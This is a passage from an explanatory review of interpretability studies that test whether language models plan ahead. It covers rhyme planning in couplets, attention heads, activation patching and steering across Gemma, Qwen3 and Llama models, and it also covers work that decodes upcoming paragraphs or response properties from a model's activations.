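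### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in answers to questions. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale", and built steering vectors from 13 questions for each noun. They then steered a model near the end of a new question, before it began answering.

In all 23 models, steering towards a noun made that noun more common in the answers. It also changed the article before the noun. For example, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" produced more answers with "a" and fewer with "an". Steering worked well on questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?". When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering raised the other to only a fraction of its usual frequency.

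A simpler explanation for the change of article is that the steering vector directly encodes "write 'a'", and that article then makes "whale" more likely. This could happen because the two nouns in each pair always take different articles. The researchers addressed a similar concern in a small experiment with Gemma 3 27B. In one question, they asked how many of 7 keys were left after 4 were lost, and started the answer with "Now there". The model normally continued with "are 3". When they steered it towards an answer of 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they only added "is" to the prompt, it never wrote "1". The steering vector therefore carried information about the number as well as the verb.

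The model was unusually easy to steer on this question. Across the questions with the answer 3, steering made the model switch to 1 only 9% of the time, and steering from 1 to 3 never changed the number. The evidence that models plan their answers in this way is therefore weaker than the evidence for rhyme.

### How later words read the plan

Maar and colleagues also studied how information about the rhyme gets from the end of the first line to the words of the second. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, two of the 672 attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, carry much of this information. While the model writes the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the line break after it.

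To measure their effect, the researchers chose four couplets in which steering at the line break changed the course of the second line. In one, the model had reached "And stood for years, enduring". It would normally continue with "every trick", to rhyme with "brick", but under steering it preferred "sun and rain". They compared the model's scores for the two continuations. The difference was −2.60 in favour of "every trick" without steering and 5.48 in favour of "sun and rain" with it. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of these two heads at the current token with their outputs from the steered run. This raised the difference to 4.61, so the two heads recovered most of the effect:

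$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.60)}{5.48 - (-2.60)} = \frac{7.21}{8.08} \approx 0.89$$

In the four couplets, the heads recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect. Feed-forward blocks in layers 30 to 39 then converted the information the heads had retrieved into particular words. Question answering relied on different heads, so the model does not seem to use one circuit for every kind of planning.

So even with a stored plan, the model has to look back to read it at each new token. The heads attend to these two tokens throughout the second line, but the information they retrieve makes a significant difference only at certain points, usually near the end.

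The heads also read both the line break and the original last word, so the plan does not fully replace the source text. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma 3 27B from attending to just one of these tokens, it still planned and rhymed well, but it did poorly when they hid both. Its second lines led most reliably to the rhyme when it could see both tokens, which suggests that the copy at the line break helps even when the model can see the original word.

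### Looking for the same planning site in smaller models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the Claude result with open transcoders in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" for cases where a model commits to a decision early and no later layer corrects it. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped before the final word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth broke off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", intervening on one token at a time.

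In the Gemma model, this left the probability of "around" at about 0.00000005 at nearly every token, but raised it to 0.457 at one. Llama showed a similar jump, to 0.777 for the word "that". This resembled the result from Claude, where only one token had any effect, but in both small models the effective token was instead the last one in the prompt, immediately before the rhyme was due. The paper originally called this token the planning site, but a July 2026 note corrects this and says that the line break has no causal effect in these models.

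The effect of a change at the last token is weak evidence of planning, because the change acts directly on the next word. Jacopin later found that even random features usually had their greatest effect at the last token, though that effect was far smaller. The models also had nothing to plan, since the prompts were missing only one word.

The follow-up study, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), therefore let the models write the whole fourth line and steered them at the line break before it. The steering changed the beginning of the line but not the rhyme. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" opened 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends with the original rhyme.

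The choice of features might explain this failure. Jacopin searched for features whose output points towards a rhyming word, which tends to find features that make the model write that word immediately. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced it back to features that were active much earlier. Jacopin also ran a test in Gemma 2 2B that did not rely on features. It used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and copied the entire vector at the line break from one poem to the other, in every layer. The rhyme followed the copied vector in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The vectors at the two line breaks differed, so they held some information about the previous word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

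Jacopin does not think this refutes the Claude result, since planning at the line break may appear only in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen report such a difference between model sizes in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). In models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, steering rhyme features changed the words before the rhyme more than ordinary random sampling did, but in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion it did not. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the two models in which Ma and Rui's patches at the line break had almost no effect, are much larger than Gemma 2 9B.

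## A rhyme looked up as the line nears its end

Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B can both write rhyming couplets, yet changing the vector at the line break hardly ever changes their rhymes. A model can rhyme without a plan there, because attention can read the sound to match from the end of the first line at any time. The model could begin the second line without having chosen a rhyme, then look up the sound when the line is nearly over. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen3 models they traced mostly work this way.

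### How Qwen3 finds a rhyme

The researchers had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that no model could complete them from memory. They then asked Qwen3 models of several sizes to write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed exactly about 60% of the time, or about 80% if we also count pairs that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". For up to 100 successful couplets per model, the researchers used transcoders to trace the rhyming word back to the features that caused it. The Claude researchers had also used transcoders, but this study used a separate one for each layer.

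In one couplet, the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the 14-billion-parameter model continued with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning when it began this line. About halfway through, features that usually appear two to four tokens before the end of a line of poetry became active. These features made attention heads attend to "stayed", which other features had marked as the end of the first line. Attention then brought features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they remained active until they led the model to write "laid". End-of-line features then made the model finish the line.

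In most of these couplets, Qwen3 retrieved only a sound, so it still had to find a word with that sound that fit the line.

Hanna and Ameisen tested each step by changing the features involved. When they made the near-end features five times stronger early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some lines kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they strongly suppressed the same features, those models rhymed less than 20% of the time, although they had rhymed all these couplets before. Suppressing the end-of-line features at the end of the first line had a similar effect. In both cases the lines remained fluent, so the changes had not simply damaged the models' writing.

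The researchers also found that suppressing the near-end features made five attention heads attend much less to the first line. Redirecting only these heads' attention to the start of the prompt made the models rhyme far less often, though suppressing the features had a stronger effect.

### A new rhyme without new preparation

Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened features for a different sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then wrote an exact rhyme for the new sound about 40% of the time, and up to 60% if shared vowels count as rhymes. These models often miss the rhyme even without steering, so 40% is a fairly strong effect.

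Backward planning also requires the plan to shape the words before the rhyme. The researchers illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

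The researchers tested for backward planning with two versions of each second line, one the model had written normally and one it had written while steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from both, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed them. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from it, but it did so about equally often from either version. Without steering, the model completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

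Steering changed the wording in the larger models, but the new wording didn't clearly make the new rhyme easier to reach. The results for the two largest models slightly favored backward planning.

Some couplets did show planning over a few words. In one, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers used features like this to steer models that were continuing children's stories. In one story, steering changed "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night". Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording.

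### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires much less foresight than rhyming. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to work out the noun one token before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen tested the models on 458 descriptions like this, which Claude 4 Sonnet wrote and they checked by hand. The correct article was "an" for 105 of them.

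All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. When the answer needed "an", the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, still always wrote "a". Accuracy rose with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

In that model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and they activated other features that made it write "an". Removing such noun features made the models less likely to write "an" where they had been right. Making the features five times stronger helped a lot where the models had been wrong. Neither change had much effect on answers that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default.

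A feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers changed the noun features while holding all other features fixed, which made the effect much weaker. The noun features therefore influenced the article partly through other features. This makes it less likely, at least for Qwen3, that the steering by Maar and colleagues changed the article only by directly raising the score of "a" or "an".

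In a similar task, models had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the correct continuation is "is 1". The smaller models mostly wrote "are", yet they almost always gave the right number afterwards, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result early enough to choose the verb. Models with 8 billion parameters or more always chose the right verb.

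Planning did not transfer automatically to other tasks. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", they had few features for the coming noun, and none chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with common ones where planning most improves their predictions. This could explain why a model prepares for a noun one word ahead but leaves a rhyme until the end of the line.

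### What the line break contains in 14 models

Ma and Rui tested whether Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters use the line break to choose a rhyme. They first trained linear probes to predict upcoming words from a single vector. On 1,200 passages of general text, used as a control, the probes lost accuracy with each additional token of distance and were no better than guessing at eight tokens ahead.

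In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than the control would suggest. They also did much better than probes at the first few tokens of the second line, which were closer to the rhyme. This fits a model that leaves the sound at the end of the first line and retrieves it later, because a model that passed the sound along from token to token should have kept it decodable at those tokens.

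The line break's advantage over the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then used activation patching to see whether the models used this information. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They ran a model on the first prompt but replaced the vector at the last word or the line break with the one from the second prompt. After one successful patch, the second line read "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

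The table shows how often the second line used the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the vector in every layer at once.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
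| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The line break had a large effect only in Gemma 3 27B, although a probe could also detect the rhyme there in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B.

Each figure comes from 100 second lines, 20 sampled from each of only five pairs of prompts. The three Qwen3 models at 7% may have a weak effect at the line break, or they may sometimes produce the other rhyme by chance, but either way 7% is far below 67%.

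The researchers also checked that a patch changed the rhyme because of what it contained, not just because it disrupted the model. When they replaced the vector at the last word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the other prompt's rhyme almost never appeared. With the correct vector for the "fright" and "fear" pair, it appeared up to 96% of the time in Gemma 3 27B and 90% in Qwen3 32B.

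### How Gemma 3 27B moves the rhyme to the line break

Ma and Rui patched Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time. In the early layers, only patches at the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, these patches lost most of their effect, and patches at the line break became effective. At layer 33, a patch at the line break produced the other rhyme 63% of the time, ranging from 40% to 90% for individual pairs. By this depth, the model had copied the rhyme information to the line break and was mostly reading it from there.

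In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patches at the last word stayed effective throughout the layers, and patches at the line break almost never worked. Steering, which the researchers tested on more prompts, gave the same result in all three models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time between layers 30 and 40. The comma between the last word and the line break is a separate token in Gemma 3, but patching it had almost no effect.

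The researchers then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head there made no measurable difference. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word. Replacing the outputs of the top three together had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five produced the other rhyme 46% of the time.

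To isolate what these five heads take from the last word, Ma and Rui first ran the original prompt with only the last word's vector replaced, and saved the heads' outputs at the line break. They then ran the original prompt unchanged and inserted just those outputs. This produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole vector at the best layer:

$$\frac{57}{63} \approx 0.90$$

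So the five heads account for about 90% of the effect, although this figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing feed-forward outputs at the line break. Adding more heads weakened the effect, down to 32% with fifteen.

### Improvising a rhyme but planning code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the first line of the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model than Claude 3.5 Haiku is thought to be. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" as the second line. They wanted to know whether Gemma had planned "habit", as Haiku had planned "rabbit", or improvised it at the end of the line.

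They use two conditions to identify a planning feature. First, its output has to point towards a word that the model will write later. Second, suppressing it early has to change the next word, change something in between, and stop the later word from appearing. They call it improvisation if a feature affects the later word only just before the model writes it.

No group of features met both conditions in the couplet. Features for "habit" mattered only when the word was due. At that point, features for sounds such as "et" combined with features for compulsion, which fit the phrase "had to grab". The researchers tentatively suggest that the model chose "habit" at the end from its sound and meaning.

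The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In 60 short Python tasks that it had solved correctly, Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. Their method was inconclusive for the other 36, where, for example, a later word might already appear in the prompt or suppressing a feature might produce nonsense.

One task was to write Python code that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from 0, so the second item is item 1. After the name of the list, the model needed a comma before it could add the instruction to sort by item 1. A feature for "1" was already active just before the model wrote this comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead and left out the instruction, so the program failed its tests. As with "an accountant", the model's choice of the comma depended on what it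 would write later.

The first condition could miss a plan for a sound, or any plan in a form that doesn't point directly to a word. Jacopin checked every active feature at the line break in four small models and found that features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line, but this check could also miss a plan in another form. Copying the entire vector at the line break avoids this problem, and when Jacopin did this in Gemma 2 2B, it also had almost no effect on the rhyme.

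### What a change at the last word can show

Two studies mostly agree in their measurements, although their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues concluded from their steering experiments that "implicit planning is a universal mechanism", while Ma and Rui concluded that all the models they tested except Gemma 3 27B rely on the last word of the first line throughout. In both studies, changing that word changed the rhyme in nearly every model, and changing the line break had a strong effect in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break in only one other model, Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

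The disagreement is mainly about how to interpret changes at the last word of the first line. If someone edits a prompt so that its first line ends in "pain" instead of "brick", any model that can rhyme will write a different rhyme, whether it chooses the word immediately or waits until the end of the next line. Changing the vector at "brick" in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt, because that vector contains little besides the word itself. Four of the five example patches that Ma and Rui print were in the first three layers.

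A successful change at the last word therefore fits both planning and deferral. It could change a plan the model has already formed or the information the model will look up later. The 40% success rate in Qwen3 is ambiguous for the same reason, since Hanna and Ameisen changed the features at the position where the model later looks up the sound.

Maar and colleagues count any earlier representation as forward planning if it encodes some property of a later word and helps to cause that word. Under this definition, a model's representation of the sound of "brick" counts as planning once the model uses it to find a rhyme. But the model has to represent the words it reads anyway, so it may not have prepared anything in advance.

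Changing the model's activations at the line break is more informative because a line break has no sound of its own, so attention has to copy the sound there from the last word. If changing only those activations changes the rhyme, later tokens must be able to use that copy. This is good evidence that the model stores the sound at a planning site, although it may still choose the rhyming word later.

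The words before the rhyme can also distinguish the two accounts, because a model that looks up the sound only near the end of a line can't use it to shape the beginning. Maar and colleagues removed only the last word of each second line and had models complete it without seeing the first line. All 23 models passed, but a model that looked up the sound two or three words before the end could still have prepared those last few words, as Qwen3 did with "in the night".

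This may explain why Qwen3 passed their test but showed little backward planning in the other one. Hanna and Ameisen also kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed each line. The steering may have been strong enough to hide a small difference in how well the two versions led up to the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues also compared the model's predictions at each token with and without steering, to see how early the rhyme matters. In one couplet by Gemma 3 27B, the second line began with "Now". The most likely next word was "it" without steering, but "all" with steering towards words that rhyme with "night". The rhyme therefore influenced the line almost from the beginning. A lookup near the end of the line cannot explain this, though a lookup at every token could.

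### Why patching might miss a stored copy

Patches at the line break failed in 13 of the 14 models, but this does not prove that those models store nothing useful there. The patch leaves the last word of the first line unchanged. If a model can get the rhyme from either the line break or that word, it may keep using the word.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this problem with a simple circuit in which component C works if either A or B works. Breaking only one of them has no effect because the other still works, so someone who tested them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Starting with both broken and restoring one is better, since restoring either makes C work again.

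The order of the text also makes the comparison unequal. The line break comes after the last word, and the model's activations there draw on that word. An early patch at the last word can therefore change both copies, while a patch at the line break can change only the copy there. This would make the last word seem more important even in a model that relied equally on both.

Maar and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in Gemma 3 27B when they hid the last word and the line break from the second line, separately and together. Similarly, in the search for attention heads in the same model, replacing one head at a time had no effect, but replacing five together did. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes this as a general problem, since standard methods for finding circuits can miss redundant paths, and other components may take over after researchers disable one.

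A better test would be to hide only the first line's last word from the second line's tokens in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. The line break could still attend to the word and copy its sound. If the models still rhymed, that would show the copy at the line break is enough to produce the rhyme. This is plausible because probes can recover the rhyme from that position in both models.

A hidden copy would not by itself explain why the wording of Qwen3's second lines did so little to set up a new rhyme. If a stored rhyme had guided the line, changing that rhyme should have changed the wording to suit the new one, wherever the model stored it. But Hanna and Ameisen's simple rule for finding rhyme features missed some of them, so their steering may have left part of the original rhyme in place.

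## What activations reveal about the next paragraph and the whole response

The first line of a couplet fixes the sound of the rhyme, but the next paragraph of an essay is much more open. A model could work out a great deal of that paragraph in advance, or almost none. To find out how much, researchers have tried to decode text a model has not yet written from its activations.

Researchers first tried to predict individual words. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues recovered information about several upcoming tokens from one activation vector. But individual words soon become unpredictable this way, and on general prose Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing. A model could still store a paragraph's subject without its wording, so Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode whole paragraphs.

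### Two decoders for the next paragraph

The researchers had the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model write about a million texts and split them into paragraphs at each double line break. They then tried to reconstruct each paragraph from the model's activations at the break just before it, using two decoders they call ParaScopes.

The first decoder transplants the activations into an empty context. The researchers saved the residual vectors from every layer at the break. They then gave the same model a prompt containing only the marker that starts every text and a double line break. They replaced the vectors at that break with the saved ones and let the model write up to 128 tokens. The new prompt contained neither the original request nor the earlier paragraphs, so anything the model wrote about them had to come from the transplanted vectors. The decoder needs no training and develops a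 method from a 2024 paper, *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*.

The second decoder uses a text autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a text into a vector and the other turns the vector back into text. The researchers chose an autoencoder called SONAR, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers. They collected what the attention and feed-forward blocks in Llama's last 12 layers had added at the break, which gave them 24 vectors of 3,072 numbers. They then trained a linear map from these to the SONAR vector of the paragraph that followed, and SONAR turned the predicted vector into text. The map has a weight for each pair of input and output numbers:

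$$24 \times 3{,}072 \times 1{,}024 \approx 75.5 \text{ million}$$

A map this large, trained on 100,000 paragraphs, can learn which subjects tend to follow which, even if the model has not prepared anything. The transplant involves no such training, but it puts the model in an unusual situation that may disrupt its writing.

### The subject comes through better than the details

To score the decoders, Pochinkov and colleagues used another model to turn the decoded paragraph and the original into vectors, then calculated their cosine similarity. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Paragraphs that Llama wrote from an empty context, without a transplant, scored 0.20 on average. Paragraphs that it rewrote after seeing all the earlier text scored 0.82, rather than 1, because Llama chooses its words partly at random.

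The transplant scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. Llama scored 0.50 when given the first five tokens of the real paragraph and no earlier context. The activations at the break therefore contain about as much decodable information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens do.

A second language model, GPT-4o mini, compared the subject and details of each decoded paragraph with the original.

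| | Transplant | Linear map | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Related subject or closer | 43% | 76% | 99% |
| Shared details with some supporting facts | 15% | 3% | 79% |

The linear map found a related subject more often than Llama did with ten revealed tokens (51%). On details with supporting facts, both decoders did worse than Llama did with five revealed tokens (17%).

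One original paragraph explained how to manage migraines by identifying their triggers. The linear map produced a repetitive paragraph about managing migraines, and the transplant produced a fluent one about sleep. Another original paragraph introduced a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The linear map described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, and the transplant produced the opening of a conference report with blanks for the year, place and field.

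### Why the full context does so much better

We would expect this gap if the model stores a gist at the break and looks up the rest in the source text. After the transplant, later tokens can read the break but nothing before it, much as in an attention ablation, so under deferral the subject should often survive and most of the details should disappear. The conference report fits this well. The break seems to have carried information about what kind of paragraph to write, but the model had no way to look up the names.

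A weak decoder could produce the same gap. SONAR loses little, since paragraphs encoded and decoded directly had a similarity of 0.94 to the originals. The linear map is more likely to be the main limit, because it can only recover information that lies along fixed directions. The transplant recovered supporting facts five times as often as the map did, so some facts must have been present at the break in a form the map could not recover. The two decoders' success across paragraphs had a correlation of only 0.43, which suggests that each misses information the other recovers.

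A plan spread over many tokens would also cause a gap, because the transplant keeps the vectors from only one token. Researchers could test this by restoring the earlier tokens a few at a time. If the details returned when they restored the last few tokens before the break, this would suggest a plan spread across those tokens. If the details returned only when they restored the passages that mention them, the model was probably looking them up.

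Some details may have been in neither a stored plan nor the earlier text. For example, the original conference paragraph gave the attendance as over 200, a figure the model may have invented as it wrote. Even with the full context, Llama's second attempt shared supporting facts with the original only 79% of the time.

### The next subject appears at the paragraph break

To see when information about the next paragraph forms, Pochinkov and colleagues had the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 write two paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. They transplanted the vectors from tokens near the break into an empty context, one token at a time, and compared what the model then wrote with the original second paragraph. The average similarity over 20 pairs of subjects was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

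The prompt named both subjects, so the model could have kept the second one ready while it wrote about the first. The low score before the break suggests that it did not. However, a vector from the middle of a sentence will lead the model to finish that sentence, so the transplant could miss a plan for the next paragraph even if the vector contains one.

Another test partly answers this objection. The researchers replaced a token near the real break with an early paragraph break, and transplanted the vectors that the model computed there. Five tokens before the real break, the similarity to the second paragraph was now 0.45. The model already had access to information about the next subject, but the break prompted it to bring that information into the transplanted vectors. Li and colleagues found something similar at the commas between tasks, where the model set up each task just before it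 was due. The effect of the early break varied a lot from token to token, and Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that a paragraph break triggers such a plan only in some cases.

They also tested which layers matter most, using two prompts that both asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. At the break between the paragraphs, they combined the lower layers' vectors from one prompt with the upper layers' vectors from the other. The first 25 of Gemma's 42 layers had little influence on the subject of the next paragraph, and layers 25 to 35 had the most. When information forms this late in the network, later tokens have few layers left to turn it into words. The test used only one pair of subjects, so the exact layers may differ for others.

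### What a reader could guess from the text alone

An essay usually keeps to one subject, so a decoder could find the subject of the next paragraph most of the time even if the vectors at the break only summarised the text so far and the model had planned nothing. The baselines for the ParaScopes do not rule this out, because the empty context contains none of the earlier text and the revealed tokens come from the next paragraph itself. The experiment with two unrelated subjects only partly avoids the problem, because the prompt revealed the second subject even though the first paragraph could not.

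A text-only baseline would help. It is a predictor that reads the same earlier text, without the model's activations, and guesses what comes next. If $T$ is the text so far, $A$ the activations and $F$ the text to come, then

$$I(A;F) \le I(T;F)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information about the continuation that the text lacks. But a probe on the activations can beat a text-only predictor if the model has already computed something about the continuation and stored it in a form that is easy to extract. If the probe does no better, the activations may hold only a record of the text so far.

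Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for stories in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, and used another language model to identify 23,355 important events and label each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. An event could have several labels. The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events. They trained the same kind of probe on vectors from an embedding model given only the text up to that point.

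The table shows how well each method predicted the next event. The scores are average precision, which is higher when a method ranks events with a label above events without it. The first column is for a method that always makes the same guess.

| Model | Same guess every time | Best text-only predictor | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
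| Gemma 4 31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

For the next event, probes on the activations predicted labels better than the text-only predictors in every model, but the text alone accounted for 57% to 81% of the probes' advantage over the constant guess. The probes could predict labels at least four events ahead, but from the second event onwards they did not reliably outperform both of the main text-only predictors. Without these predictors, a study might have concluded that the models planned four events ahead, but the evidence only supports planning one event ahead.

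A better text-only predictor could shrink even that advantage. For three of the models, predictors given only the recent text did better on the next event than the text-only predictors in the table, though still worse than predictors given the activations.

Jung and colleagues also steered OLMo with the direction their probe found for changes in relationships. They added it at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model wrote. At a medium-high strength, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points, or fell by 24 when they subtracted the direction. The same approach failed in Gemma, even though the probe worked well there. Because they steered throughout the story, the OLMo result shows that the direction can influence what happens, but not that the model had stored the next event at the end of the previous one.

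### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

A plan for a whole response would have to form around the end of the prompt. Pochinkov and colleagues looked for one by training another linear map from Llama's activations at the line break after the prompt to the SONAR vector for an outline of the finished text. Of the decoded outlines, 54% had a related subject, and only 24% shared even minimal details with the real outline. An outline about the discovery of *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, was decoded as one about small dinosaurs. An outline about student loans became a list that repeated "Increased Expenditure".

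The researchers suggest that Llama either does not plan at this scale or does not store the plan in a form a linear map can extract. They lean towards the first explanation because Gemma's activations contained so little about the second paragraph before the break. But Gemma is a different model, and the outlines may also have been harder for SONAR to represent than ordinary paragraphs.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked for much less than an outline. They used the activations at the end of the prompt to predict six properties of the response:

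| Property | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Follow an ordinary instruction |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem |
| Choice of animal | Continue a story by introducing a new animal |
| Final answer | Explain first, then choose an option |
| Whether the answer is correct | Answer a hard multiple-choice question |
| Whether its verdict matches the facts | Discuss a statement, then agree or disagree |

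The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and the main experiments used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values in models trained to follow instructions, and less strongly in their base versions. For the other four properties, the probes did clearly better than random guessing. They also kept some of their accuracy on a different set of prompts for the same task, and they generally predicted better when trained on larger models in a family.

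Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt. But they compared the probes only with random guessing, and the prompt gives clues to many of these properties that a reader could use without seeing inside the model. A request to explain why oceans matter will usually get a longer answer than a request for a capital city, and harder mathematics problems tend to need more steps. If a story begins with a girl going for a walk, a bird is more likely to appear than a shark.

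One result shows that a probe can find this information even when the model cannot report it accurately. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before giving them, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the other models did only slightly better. The probes were far more accurate, but a text-only predictor might also have done better than the models' own estimates.

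Dong and colleagues then tested how the signal changed as the model wrote. For both the choice of animal and whether an answer was correct, the probes were accurate at the start, less accurate in the middle, and accurate again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, concentrates on individual words in the middle, and returns to the overall plan once it has more context. A simpler explanation could account for at least part of this pattern. The researchers trained the probes at the end of the prompt, and the model may have stored the same information in a different form by the middle of the response. Towards the end of the response, the words just before the animal also make it easier to guess.

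Another problem is that Dong and colleagues always had the model take its most likely next token, so each prompt led to only one response. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the same story might continue with a fox or an owl. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) uses several sampled responses to each prompt and predicts both the average of the later activations and how they vary between responses. If a prompt leaves the animal open, the right prediction is then a range of possibilities instead of one animal.

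### Swapping the end of the prompt

If the model has chosen an animal by the end of the prompt and uses that choice, changing the activations there should change the animal. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in an appendix to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, after first repeating the probing experiment on the four most common animals in each model's stories. The probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 (1 is perfect) in nearly every layer of Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used. It scored about 0.6 in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and below 0.5 in the other Qwen3 models.

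The researchers then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They copied the vectors at the last token of the second prompt into the first, in every layer, and let the model continue the story. The model computes the first word directly from those vectors, so it had to be the word that the second prompt would have produced. But the animal changed to the one from the second story less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and it did not change in over 70% of cases.

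This is strong evidence that the last token does not hold a plan that is enough by itself to determine the animal. It is weaker evidence against any plan at all, because the model could have stored the choice at several tokens and the patch replaced only one. The model could also still read the original first sentence, so it could have worked out a suitable animal again when it had to write the word. In that case, the probe and the model would be using the same clues in the story at different times.

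There was also little sign that the model prepared for the animal in the words before it. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage where a girl and her father were polishing their car. Many animals can be small and curious, so the model could have written those words before choosing the fox. Hanna and Ameisen think planning is unlikely here for this reason, though the patch worked somewhat better in Llama 3 8B than in the Qwen3 models.

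### Measuring the planning horizon without a probe

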